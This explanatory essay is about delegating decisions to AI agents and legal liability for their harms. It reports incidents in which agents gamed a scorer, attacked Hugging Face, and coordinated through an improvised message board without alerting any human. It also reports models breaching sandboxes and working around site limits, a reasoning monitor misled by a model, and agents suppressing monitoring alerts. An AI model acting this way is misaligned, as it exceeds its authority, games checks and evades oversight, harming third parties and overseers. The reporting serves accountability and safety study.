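An agent also has to identify who is entitled to instruct it. In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave AI agents lasting memory, email accounts, chat access, file storage and the ability to run commands. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers.

Shapira and colleagues describe 11 cases. Agents carried out requests from people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and were vulnerable to people posing as someone else. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. The researchers conclude that responsibility for the resulting harm is unresolved, and call on lawyers and policymakers to address it. Because they picked cases to illustrate what can go wrong, the study shows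 that these failures happen but not how often.

The refund agent spends its day talking to people other than its owner, some of whom want money they are not owed. A customer could hide an instruction to the agent in the photograph of her boots. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the security startup Gray Swan tested models against hidden instructions of this kind. Within 15 attacks, testers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and an open model from Nvidia 94.3% of the time. The risk therefore depends heavily on the choice of model, though even the best one sometimes followed the hidden instructions.

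### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, nobody outside OpenAI misled the agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account of their behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. To prove it has succeeded, an agent has to retrieve secret data called a flag. Each agent was told that it could use only one specified flaw and would fail if it used any other method. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone.

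Many of the tasks were impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and one found it could leave messages for others in a service OpenAI provided for installing software. About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which gave them access to private data and code.

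OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The agents apparently wanted a passing score. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject flags obtained this way, so they set out to learn how the scorer worked and fool it. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, and found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI's own report puts more weight on stealing solutions. On either account, the agents were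 pursuing the score they had been told to achieve, but by means their instructions ruled out.

The agents often recognised that the attack exceeded their authority. One wrote in its reasoning that the user had authorised only the target server. Another noted that the attack was out of scope, but also that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part, and it carried on. A few held back. One refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, although it had found the login details that the attack relied on. Wijk and colleagues found that such concerns rarely limited what agents did. They identified only between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

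Agents still escalated decisions, but to other agents. One agent asked the board for consent before sending an email, and another asked it to contain a security problem. A single coordinator issued hundreds of assignments, and recipients often passed work further down. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to that coordinator. An owner who relies on agents to escalate difficult decisions therefore has to specify that those decisions go to a person.

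Most of OpenAI's agents never joined the board, but the few that did influenced one another strongly. When the attack began, 533 agents were already using the board, and over 90% of them took part. A shop that tests one refund agent alone might miss behaviour that appears once 50 of them can exchange messages.

### What people at OpenAI had decided

Several human choices made the intrusion possible. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its commercial products use, because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability. About 95% of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. In some training tasks, OpenAI's automated grading had also rewarded agents for getting around the intended setup, and they did so more often as training went on.

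Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the experts who built ExploitGym had suspected that some tasks were impossible. OpenAI still gave some agents budgets that let them keep trying for days.

People also missed warnings. In May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board and some agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI found that they had taken control of the software service. It fixed the flaw they had used and restarted the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood why the message board mattered.

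Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. OpenAI received the alert that led to its own discovery on 19 July and connected the two events the next day. If OpenAI had given a named person the authority and duty to stop the June run, that person might have prevented the attack, but only if they had recognised what the alert meant.

OpenAI later tested the agents with the instructions and surrounding software of Codex, its commercial coding agent. In preliminary experiments, their tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. This suggests the disabled controls matter a great deal, although OpenAI was assessing its own product after an embarrassing failure.

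The outside investigation had limits too. It covered one week and seven agreed questions, which did not include how the behaviour arose in training or whether the safeguards were adequate. OpenAI could redact the report, although Wijk and colleagues say they stand by their conclusions. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the transcripts, and found that it tended to adopt the perspective of the agents it was reviewing. One reader argued in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* that the work should not be called independent because the investigators' future access depended on OpenAI's goodwill.

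### Four cases at Anthropic

The intrusion prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It first reported three incidents among 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found a fourth in August, among transcripts its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

In each case, Claude had to find a flag in a simulated hacking exercise. It was told that it had no internet access, but an error in the test setup gave it access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. The fourth case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which was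 unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failure, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it had changed its mind. When it gave separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task, they were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic calls the original model's reasoning biased, meaning that the model read the evidence in whatever way let it continue. It also found that the model was reckless, or willing to keep pursuing the task even when that could cause harm. It found no attempt to conceal what had happened and no goal beyond the exercise.

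The result for Opus 4.7 may be the most useful to an owner, because it shows that clear limits help with some models. None of the instructions stated which systems Claude was allowed to attack. When Anthropic reran parts of the exercise with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour when given stronger hints that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

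The incidents also exposed a weakness in automated monitoring. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the model has acted. It missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. The refund agent could similarly mislead a reviewer by describing a late claim as an approved exception. A reviewer that checked the purchase date in the order record would be harder to mislead.

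At least one such case did not start with a mistake in the setup. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the UK AI Security Institute reported a case in which the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has also documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

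### Working around a restriction

All of these agents had been told to hack something, an instruction a refund agent would never be given. Anthropic's October review is more relevant to ordinary work because many of its cases began with harmless tasks. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the review describes most of the behaviour as persistence. When Claude couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping.

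In one evaluation, a university's public analysis tool returned an error, and Claude Mythos Preview used a flaw in the university's server to complete the calculation. In another, Mythos 5 was asked to work out where a photo was taken. It couldn't click through a local government's property map as a person would, so it found access codes in the page's settings and queried the map's server directly, reaching data that normally costs money. In a third, Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to stop before the final step of an online form. It submitted the form several times, apparently because it expected another confirmation page, so this looks more like a misunderstanding than persistence.

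Haiku 4.5 also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic took more than two months to find the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic judged the cases to have had "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair for the cases it found, but the pattern is a concern for anyone who relies on limits. Suppose a customer has a valid claim for $150, the refund agent's limit is $100, and no clerk is available until morning. An agent that treats the limit as an obstacle could pay her $75 twice. The customer would be happy and each payment would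 be within the agent's authority, but together they would exceed the limit.

The shop could prevent this by having the payment system add up everything paid on an order and refuse any payment that would take the total over $100 without a clerk's approval. The agent could not override this limit, but it might find a way around it, such as issuing a voucher.

Anthropic has also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and begun removing training tasks that reward models for getting around restrictions. Its new blocking tools stopped every reported case in the company's tests, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. But Anthropic built the tools with those cases in mind, so the result is weak evidence that they would stop new workarounds.

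### What a cheating rate measures

Gray Swan has tried to put numbers on this kind of behaviour. In December 2026, it launched a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking, which means satisfying a check without doing the task the check was meant to measure. An agent told to reduce the number of open complaints, for instance, might close them unread. Across 25 scenarios, the rates included:

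| Model | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash would not cheat on 62.8% of refund claims. Gray Swan designed the scenarios to give models a chance to cheat, and most claims offer little reason to. How often an agent cheats at work depends on how often it gets a chance as well as how often it takes one:

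cheating per month = number of tasks × share that offer a chance × rate when there is a chance

Suppose the shop handles 10,000 claims a month, and 50 of them give the agent an easy way to look successful without doing the job. At the rates in the table, the best model would cheat about once every two and a half months, and the worst about 31 times a month. If 1,000 claims gave the agent that opportunity, the best model would cheat about 8 times a month and the worst about 628. The shop can use the tracker to help choose a model, but not to find out how many of its own claims make cheating easy.

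Even the rate at which agents exceed their authority when they have the chance may not carry over to real work. With only 25 scenarios, a different selection could change the results. Models may also behave differently when they think they are being tested. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. A test could therefore make a model look worse than it would be in real work, or better if the model behaves well because it suspects someone is watching.

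Anthropic's figures show how much the choice of situation matters. Its first search covered several models and many situations that gave them no particular incentive to exceed the permitted scope, and it found one incident for every 47,000 evaluation runs. But when Anthropic tried to provoke such behavior in one model, Mythos 5, with an exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, the model took severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

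Gray Swan warns against taking comfort from a low rate of cheating. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan wants rates "very close to 0%" because agents have many chances to cheat each day. The shop creates more of these chances when it sets a target the agent can't honestly meet, such as closing every complaint within two minutes.

### Better models or limited ones

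This evidence can be read as a sign that the problem is being solved. In Anthropic's exercise, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for the older Mythos 5. OpenAI's models lead Gray Swan's table only months after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the best aligned the company has made and tells users they can delegate to it with more confidence. Technical limits add protection that doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

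Delegation may be tolerable at present largely because agents can't yet do much harm. METR (October 2026) gives this view some support. It reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

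If METR is right, progress on Epoch's tasks would remove some of the current protection. For example, if a new model oversteps its authority a quarter as often as the old one but can do ten times as much damage each time, the expected harm is two and a half times as great.

For refunds, the first reading is more convincing. However capable the agent is, it can lose only what the payment system lets it pay. METR was considering catastrophes, which an agent handling refunds could not cause. METR's argument is much stronger when an agent can write and run its own code on a company's servers, because a more capable agent is then more likely to find a way around its limits. OpenAI's agents did this in July by finding flaws that nobody at the company knew about.

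Neither reading helps much with an agent that has been given an impossible task. Agents in the Hugging Face attack that considered reporting it saw no easy way to do so, and the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other systems after failing to abort its exercise. The shop can avoid putting its agent in that position by giving it an approved way to leave a claim undecided, and by not counting that as a failure when measuring its performance.

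## Who answers when a delegated decision does harm

Even an agent with sensible limits will sometimes harm someone. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether anyone is to blame when that happens, while courts and legislatures have had to deal with the narrower question of who has to pay.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines would do things for which nobody is responsible. The argument has five steps:

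1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control. They have to know the relevant facts and be free to choose between alternatives.
2. Somebody controls an ordinary machine. Its manual tells the operator what it will do, so the operator answers for the results when it works as specified, and the manufacturer answers when it doesn't.
3. A learning machine changes its behaviour during use, so its manufacturer can't predict what it will do in a particular case.
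4. The operator often can't supervise it either, because it works too fast or has information the operator lacks.
5. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be fairly responsible.

Society could avoid the gap by doing without such machines, but Matthias thinks they are too useful for most people to accept that.

Matthias gives the example of lifts that learn the traffic patterns of an office tower. They leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the firm a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had adjusted themselves since it installed them. In a footnote, however, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. This is a large concession, because people decided to sell and install the lifts even if nobody controlled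 them that morning.

The third step also fits a refund agent imperfectly. The model behind it typically stays the same between updates, so the shop can test it beforehand, though not on every story a customer might tell. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents on the ground that no user, developer or deployer has complete control of what an agent does. But complete control is a very demanding standard, since no employer has it even over a clerk.

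### Three replies

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2021) rejects the first step and argues that responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology and doesn't depend on a fixed test of control. *Find the Gap* (2024) supports this part of the reply by pointing out that people constantly answer for things they didn't fully know about or control, so a lack of knowledge or control can't open a gap by itself.

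Tigard also poses a dilemma, which Danaher summarises in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022). If we can trace the harm to a human, that human is responsible and there is no responsibility gap. If we can't, and we can't sensibly blame the machine either, then it is a mistake to demand that anyone be responsible. The second half may be philosophically sound, but it offers little to the person who was harmed.

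Tigard suggests practical remedies, such as taking measures against designers afterwards and correcting the machine. *Mele's Digital Zygote* (2025) objects that measures against designers work only if someone can trace the harm to the system they built. Correcting a fault later also does nothing to stop developers from releasing unsafe products.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, disputes the last step, arguing that people who believe in gaps have not made clear when one occurs or shown why it would matter. Königs is not persuaded that gaps have bad consequences, but that is partly a factual question, which depends on whether something other than moral blame can make firms careful.

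Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps can open but denies that they are always bad. In a tragic choice, two duties conflict and whoever chooses has to leave one unmet. A doctor who has time to save only one of two patients fails the other whatever she does. She can pretend there was a right answer, hand the choice to a colleague, or make it herself and live with it. Handing it to a colleague moves the burden to another person, while a machine may remove it, but only if nobody then insists on finding a human to blame.

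Danaher limits this claim to some cases, and refunds are hardly among them. Whether to refund shoes with a split sole has a right answer, and a shop that gets it wrong has made a mistake. The relief he describes is also for the person who would have had to choose, who is not usually the person harmed.

Much of the disagreement comes from using "responsibility" to mean several things. Danaher describes a European Commission report on driverless cars that distinguishes five things that may be missing after a machine does harm: someone to explain it publicly, someone to blame, someone to pay, someone who had a duty to prevent it, and anyone willing to take responsibility at all. Some of these can be missing when others are present. In Matthias's example, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Nobody is to blame, so society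 shares the cost. Matthias mentions insurance and taxation as ways to do this. The law can therefore make someone pay without settling who deserves blame.

### One wrongful refusal

Suppose a customer returns her $60 boots, and the shop's AI refund agent denies the refund, marks her as a fraudster and closes her account, which held $340 in store credit. The agent had counted returns by street address, and she lives in a block where 40 households share one. Four parties contributed to this. A model maker supplied the AI model. A software vendor built it into a refund agent and designed the agent to count returns by address. The shop deployed the agent, and the shop's head of customer service told it to close any account with more than five returns in a month.

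The customer has four possible routes to compensation. The outline here follows US law, which varies between states.

The first is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. She would argue that the shop never tested the agent on shared addresses and gave her no person to appeal to. She doesn't have to show that anyone controlled the decision, so Matthias's first step doesn't apply. In a 1947 ruling, the American judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. If a $500 test would have prevented ten wrongful closures at $400 each, the shop should have run it.

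The vendor designed the address count, so it could face a negligence claim, but American courts often reject such claims when the loss is purely financial and the two sides have no contract with each other. The head of customer service could also be personally negligent, though customers rarely sue an employee when they can sue the employer.

That is because of the second route, responsibility for someone else's acts. An employer answers for what employees do in the course of their jobs, even if the employer did nothing wrong, so the shop answers for the instruction about five returns. An AI agent is not an employee, and in American law it is not a legal agent either, because a program can't be a party to that relationship. The law treats it as a tool of whoever uses it, so the agent's refusal usually counts as the shop's. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whom Danaher cites, reaches a similar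 conclusion in ethics by comparing machines to subordinates whom people supervise and direct.

The analogy with employees is less settled when an AI agent exceeds its authority. A firm is generally bound by a human agent's promise if the customer reasonably believed the agent had the authority to make it. An offer of $90 for $60 boots might pass that test, because the extra $30 could be compensation for the trouble, but an offer of $6,000 would not.

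The third route is a product defect claim against the vendor and perhaps the model maker. A product can be defective because of its design or because the maker failed to warn of a danger. Under strict product liability, the court examines the product, so a careful maker can still be liable for a defective one. Lawyers suing AI companies tend to plead both strict liability and negligence. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges design defect and failure to warn under each. According to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, Florida also included both negligence and strict liability among its ten claims. Both suits name OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants.

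Product liability is a poor route for the customer. American courts have not settled when software counts as a product, and the law mainly covers injury and property damage, whereas her loss is financial.

The last route is liability without fault, which includes strict product liability and contract. If the shop's terms entitle her to a refund, it owes her the $60 and the $340 no matter how careful it was or whether a person or an AI agent made the decision. This is her easiest claim, though it doesn't cover the false accusation. Outside contract and products, liability without fault applies mostly to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, which don't include handling refunds.

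| Party | Her best claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Contract for the $400, negligence for the accusation | Finding out why it refused her |
| Head of customer service | Personal negligence | The shop is the easier target and has more money |
| Software vendor | Negligence or product defect | Purely financial loss and no contract with her |
| Model maker | Product defect | The fault was in the address count, so the model may have worked as intended |

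The shop will therefore probably pay first. It could then try to recover the money from the vendor, but software contracts often cap what the vendor owes. Wang (2026) argues in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that the deploying firm should have the final say over an agent's actions because it knows the context and bears the consequences. Wang warns that giving the final say to the model maker would produce "authority without consequence". The refund case shows the opposite danger, because the shop bears the consequences of an address count it may never have seen.

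### The airline and its chatbot

In the best-known ruling on this subject, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada in February 2024 to pay Jake Moffatt C$812.02 in damages, interest and fees. The airline's chatbot had told him in 2022 that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy required passengers to apply before they flew, and it refused to pay.

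The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) recounts the case because of the airline's defence. Air Canada argued, in the tribunal's paraphrase, that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so the case followed the first route, the deployer's own negligence.

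*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a limited guide to liability for AI agents. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information, whereas a refund agent moves money. Moffatt also had unusually good evidence, since he had kept a screenshot of what the chatbot told him. But the airline's defence failed because a company that puts software in front of its customers has chosen to communicate through it, and that reasoning applies more widely.

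A few philosophers take the idea of a responsible machine more seriously than the tribunal did. Danaher reports that Christian List finds it plausible to treat some AI systems like group agents, such as companies, and assign them a form of legal responsibility. But companies can bear liability partly because they own things, and a chatbot with no assets couldn't have paid Moffatt his C$812.02.

### What California's AB 316 rules out

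The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil case by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025. GovBuddy's *AB 316* explains that bills without an urgency clause normally take effect the following January, so the rule has applied since 1 January 2026.

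The Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with this argument, so the law was a precaution. It does not make anyone liable. A plaintiff still has to prove every part of the case, and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, stressed that the law doesn't make that any easier.

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had feared that courts would read the bill as a ban on any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Amendments on 2 September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remain available (California Legislature floor analysis, 2025). A defendant may still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

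In the refund case, the shop could not defend itself by saying that the agent had closed the account on its own. It could still blame the vendor's address count, and the vendor could reply that the shop had chosen the limit of five returns.

Matthias's argument can also return as a defence based on foreseeability. Defendants in California can no longer argue that the AI acted by itself, but they can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. With an autonomous system, both arguments may rest on the same facts, so courts will have to distinguish them.

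### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, beginning a much larger test of foreseeability. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC, and up to 100 others whom the state may identify later.

The state is suing OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI promised secure testing and constant oversight but broke its own internal policies. It also claims public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the possible harm to businesses,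 public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

California describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were unpredictable and skilled at hacking, removed their safeguards for testing, put them in an environment they could escape from, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out. The company had also been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

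Matthias treats a machine's unpredictability as a reason not to blame its maker, while California thinks the maker should have taken more care because of it. The state's position is more convincing on these facts. Nobody could have predicted that about 700 agents would attack that particular company, but courts generally ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm that occurred. An escape from a hacking test is the kind of harm that a sealed test environment exists to prevent. OpenAI can reply that its staff saw the warnings but did not understand them. The strength of that defense depends on whether reasonable staff would have understood them.

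OpenAI has so far answered California's lawsuit in public statements but not in court. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri's objection that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. That complaint is fair, given the similar incidents at Anthropic, but other companies' failures would not show that OpenAI took enough care. Pusateri also told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

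The state wants court orders to change how OpenAI tests its models. It also wants the company to give up profits from the alleged violations and return any money it obtained improperly, and it seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total penalty could be trivial or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. If each of a million misled customers were counted the same way, it would be $5 billion. None of this is designed to compensate Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim.

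### Making developers pay

Some members of the US Congress want to make developers liable by statute for their models' unintended actions against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes their proposal, the SAFE AI Act, which is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed.

A rule like this would suit the Hugging Face case, in which the developer ran the agents and had no dealings with the victim. It would suit the refund desk less well, because the model's developer has never seen the shop's returns policy and can't stop the head of customer service from setting a careless limit. If the developer paid for every wrongful refusal, the shop would have less reason to test its agent. The rule would work best if developers paid for faults in the model and deployers paid for faults in how they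 used it, but a court would then have to decide which kind of fault caused the harm.

The European Union considered two laws but dropped one, the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission had proposed in 2022. It would have helped people who sue over negligence involving AI by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Each member state's own law therefore still governs negligence claims.

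The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, a question that American courts have left open. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim without proving fault, including against the maker of a defective component, which could include the company that supplied the model. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court may presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, provided the claimant shows that this is likely. A maker also stays responsible for defects that arise from its later updates.

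The directive still wouldn't compensate the customer with the boots, because it covers death, injury, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data, but not purely financial loss. If the agent had wiped the family photographs from her phone, she might have a claim. Most harm from agents that handle refunds, bookings or payments will be financial, so Europe's main AI liability law covers little of the work that companies are now delegating.

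### Whether insurance covers it

Whether a liable company can pay often depends on its insurance. Collard (2026), an executive at the security company KnowBe4, warns in the column *AI acts like an employee* that a policy may not cover a breach caused by an "autonomous error". Collard cites no policy, but insurers have begun to write such exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses, for use from January 2026, that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. By contrast, insurers at Lloyd's of London started in 2025 to back a policy from the startup Armilla that covers losses when AI tools perform badly.

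Since the exclusions are optional, whether insurance covers what an agent does depends on the shop's policy. An ordinary general liability policy might pay if the customer sued over the false accusation, because such policies often cover defamation, but it would not normally pay the refund the shop owed her. A policy with an AI exclusion might cover neither.

Insurance can also make companies more careful if the insurer inspects the agent or charges more for a risky one. To do that, the insurer needs some idea of how often agents fail. The linked mistakes described earlier make this harder, because insurers rely on only a few customers having serious losses in the same year, and a fault in one popular model could affect thousands of policyholders in the same week.

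### How much of the gap liability closes

Supporters of delegation can argue that liability makes the philosophical dispute unimportant. If the shop has to compensate everyone its agent harms, victims get their money and the shop has a reason to be careful, whether or not anyone deserves blame. In the earlier break-even rule, liability makes the shop include the customer's loss in L, the cost of a mistake.

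This works only as well as victims can enforce it. In the earlier example, a $2 review of a $400 claim prevented an average loss of $8. Suppose the customer bears that loss, and let q be the share of wronged customers who recover it from the shop. The shop then saves only $8 × q per review, so reviewing is worth the $2 to the shop only if q is above 25%. If one wronged customer in ten recovers the loss, the shop saves $0.80 per review and has no financial reason to spend the $2.

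When the loss is small, the victim's chance of recovering it is probably low. Most people won't sue over a $60 refund, and many won't know they had a valid claim. A court could make up for this by raising the damages, for example to ten times the loss if one victim in ten recovers. Public authorities can also act for many people at once, as California is doing with its per-violation penalties.

In some cases of harm, no victim knows what happened. According to California's complaint against OpenAI, the company told state investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Not all of these incidents were attacks on outsiders, but anyone harmed in an undisclosed one would have had trouble finding out whom to sue. The state also cites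 OpenAI's own report that internal agents were able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press. If an agent can do that, even the company responsible may lack evidence of what happened.

Harm is harder to trace to its source when several companies' agents deal with one another. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for autonomous agents may become too diffuse to have much effect. A deploying firm can reduce the problem by keeping records that link each action to the agent that took it, the instruction it followed and the person who set its limits. Lawmakers could encourage this by letting courts presume against a firm that kept no records.

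Holding a firm liable also takes time. Moffatt waited more than a year for his C$812.02, even though the tribunal was meant to be quick. A refund agent that handles 10,000 claims a month would decide another 150,000 in 15 months. The threat of liability can work faster than the courts, because a firm that expects to pay later may correct the agent at once. But a firm that hasn't noticed the fault will not respond to the threat, nor will a manager who expects to leave before the firm has to pay.

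Finally, the liable party may be unable to pay. Suppose 50 shops use the same vendor's refund agent, and a faulty update would cost each of them $100,000, or $5 million in all. If the vendor is a startup with $1 million, the shops would recover at most 20 cents on the dollar. The vendor also has too little incentive to prevent the fault. Suppose the fault has a 1% chance of occurring, and a $20,000 test would eliminate that risk. The vendor ought to run the test, because it would prevent an average loss of $50,000. But the vendor can lose at most $1 million, so the test would save it only $10,000 on average, and it does better financially by skipping the test.

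Compulsory insurance could deal with this, as it does for drivers, if insurers are willing to sell it. If banks make customers bear the losses caused by the customers' own AI agents, as some have warned, a customer who loses her savings may also have no one else to claim from.

An agent may keep running after the company that deployed it has closed. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes a hypothetical AI system that people still trust to settle disputes after its owner has gone. A victim of such a system could prove that it caused the harm and still have nobody to sue. A deposit or insurance policy arranged in advance could pay the victim, but somebody would also need a way to switch the agent off.
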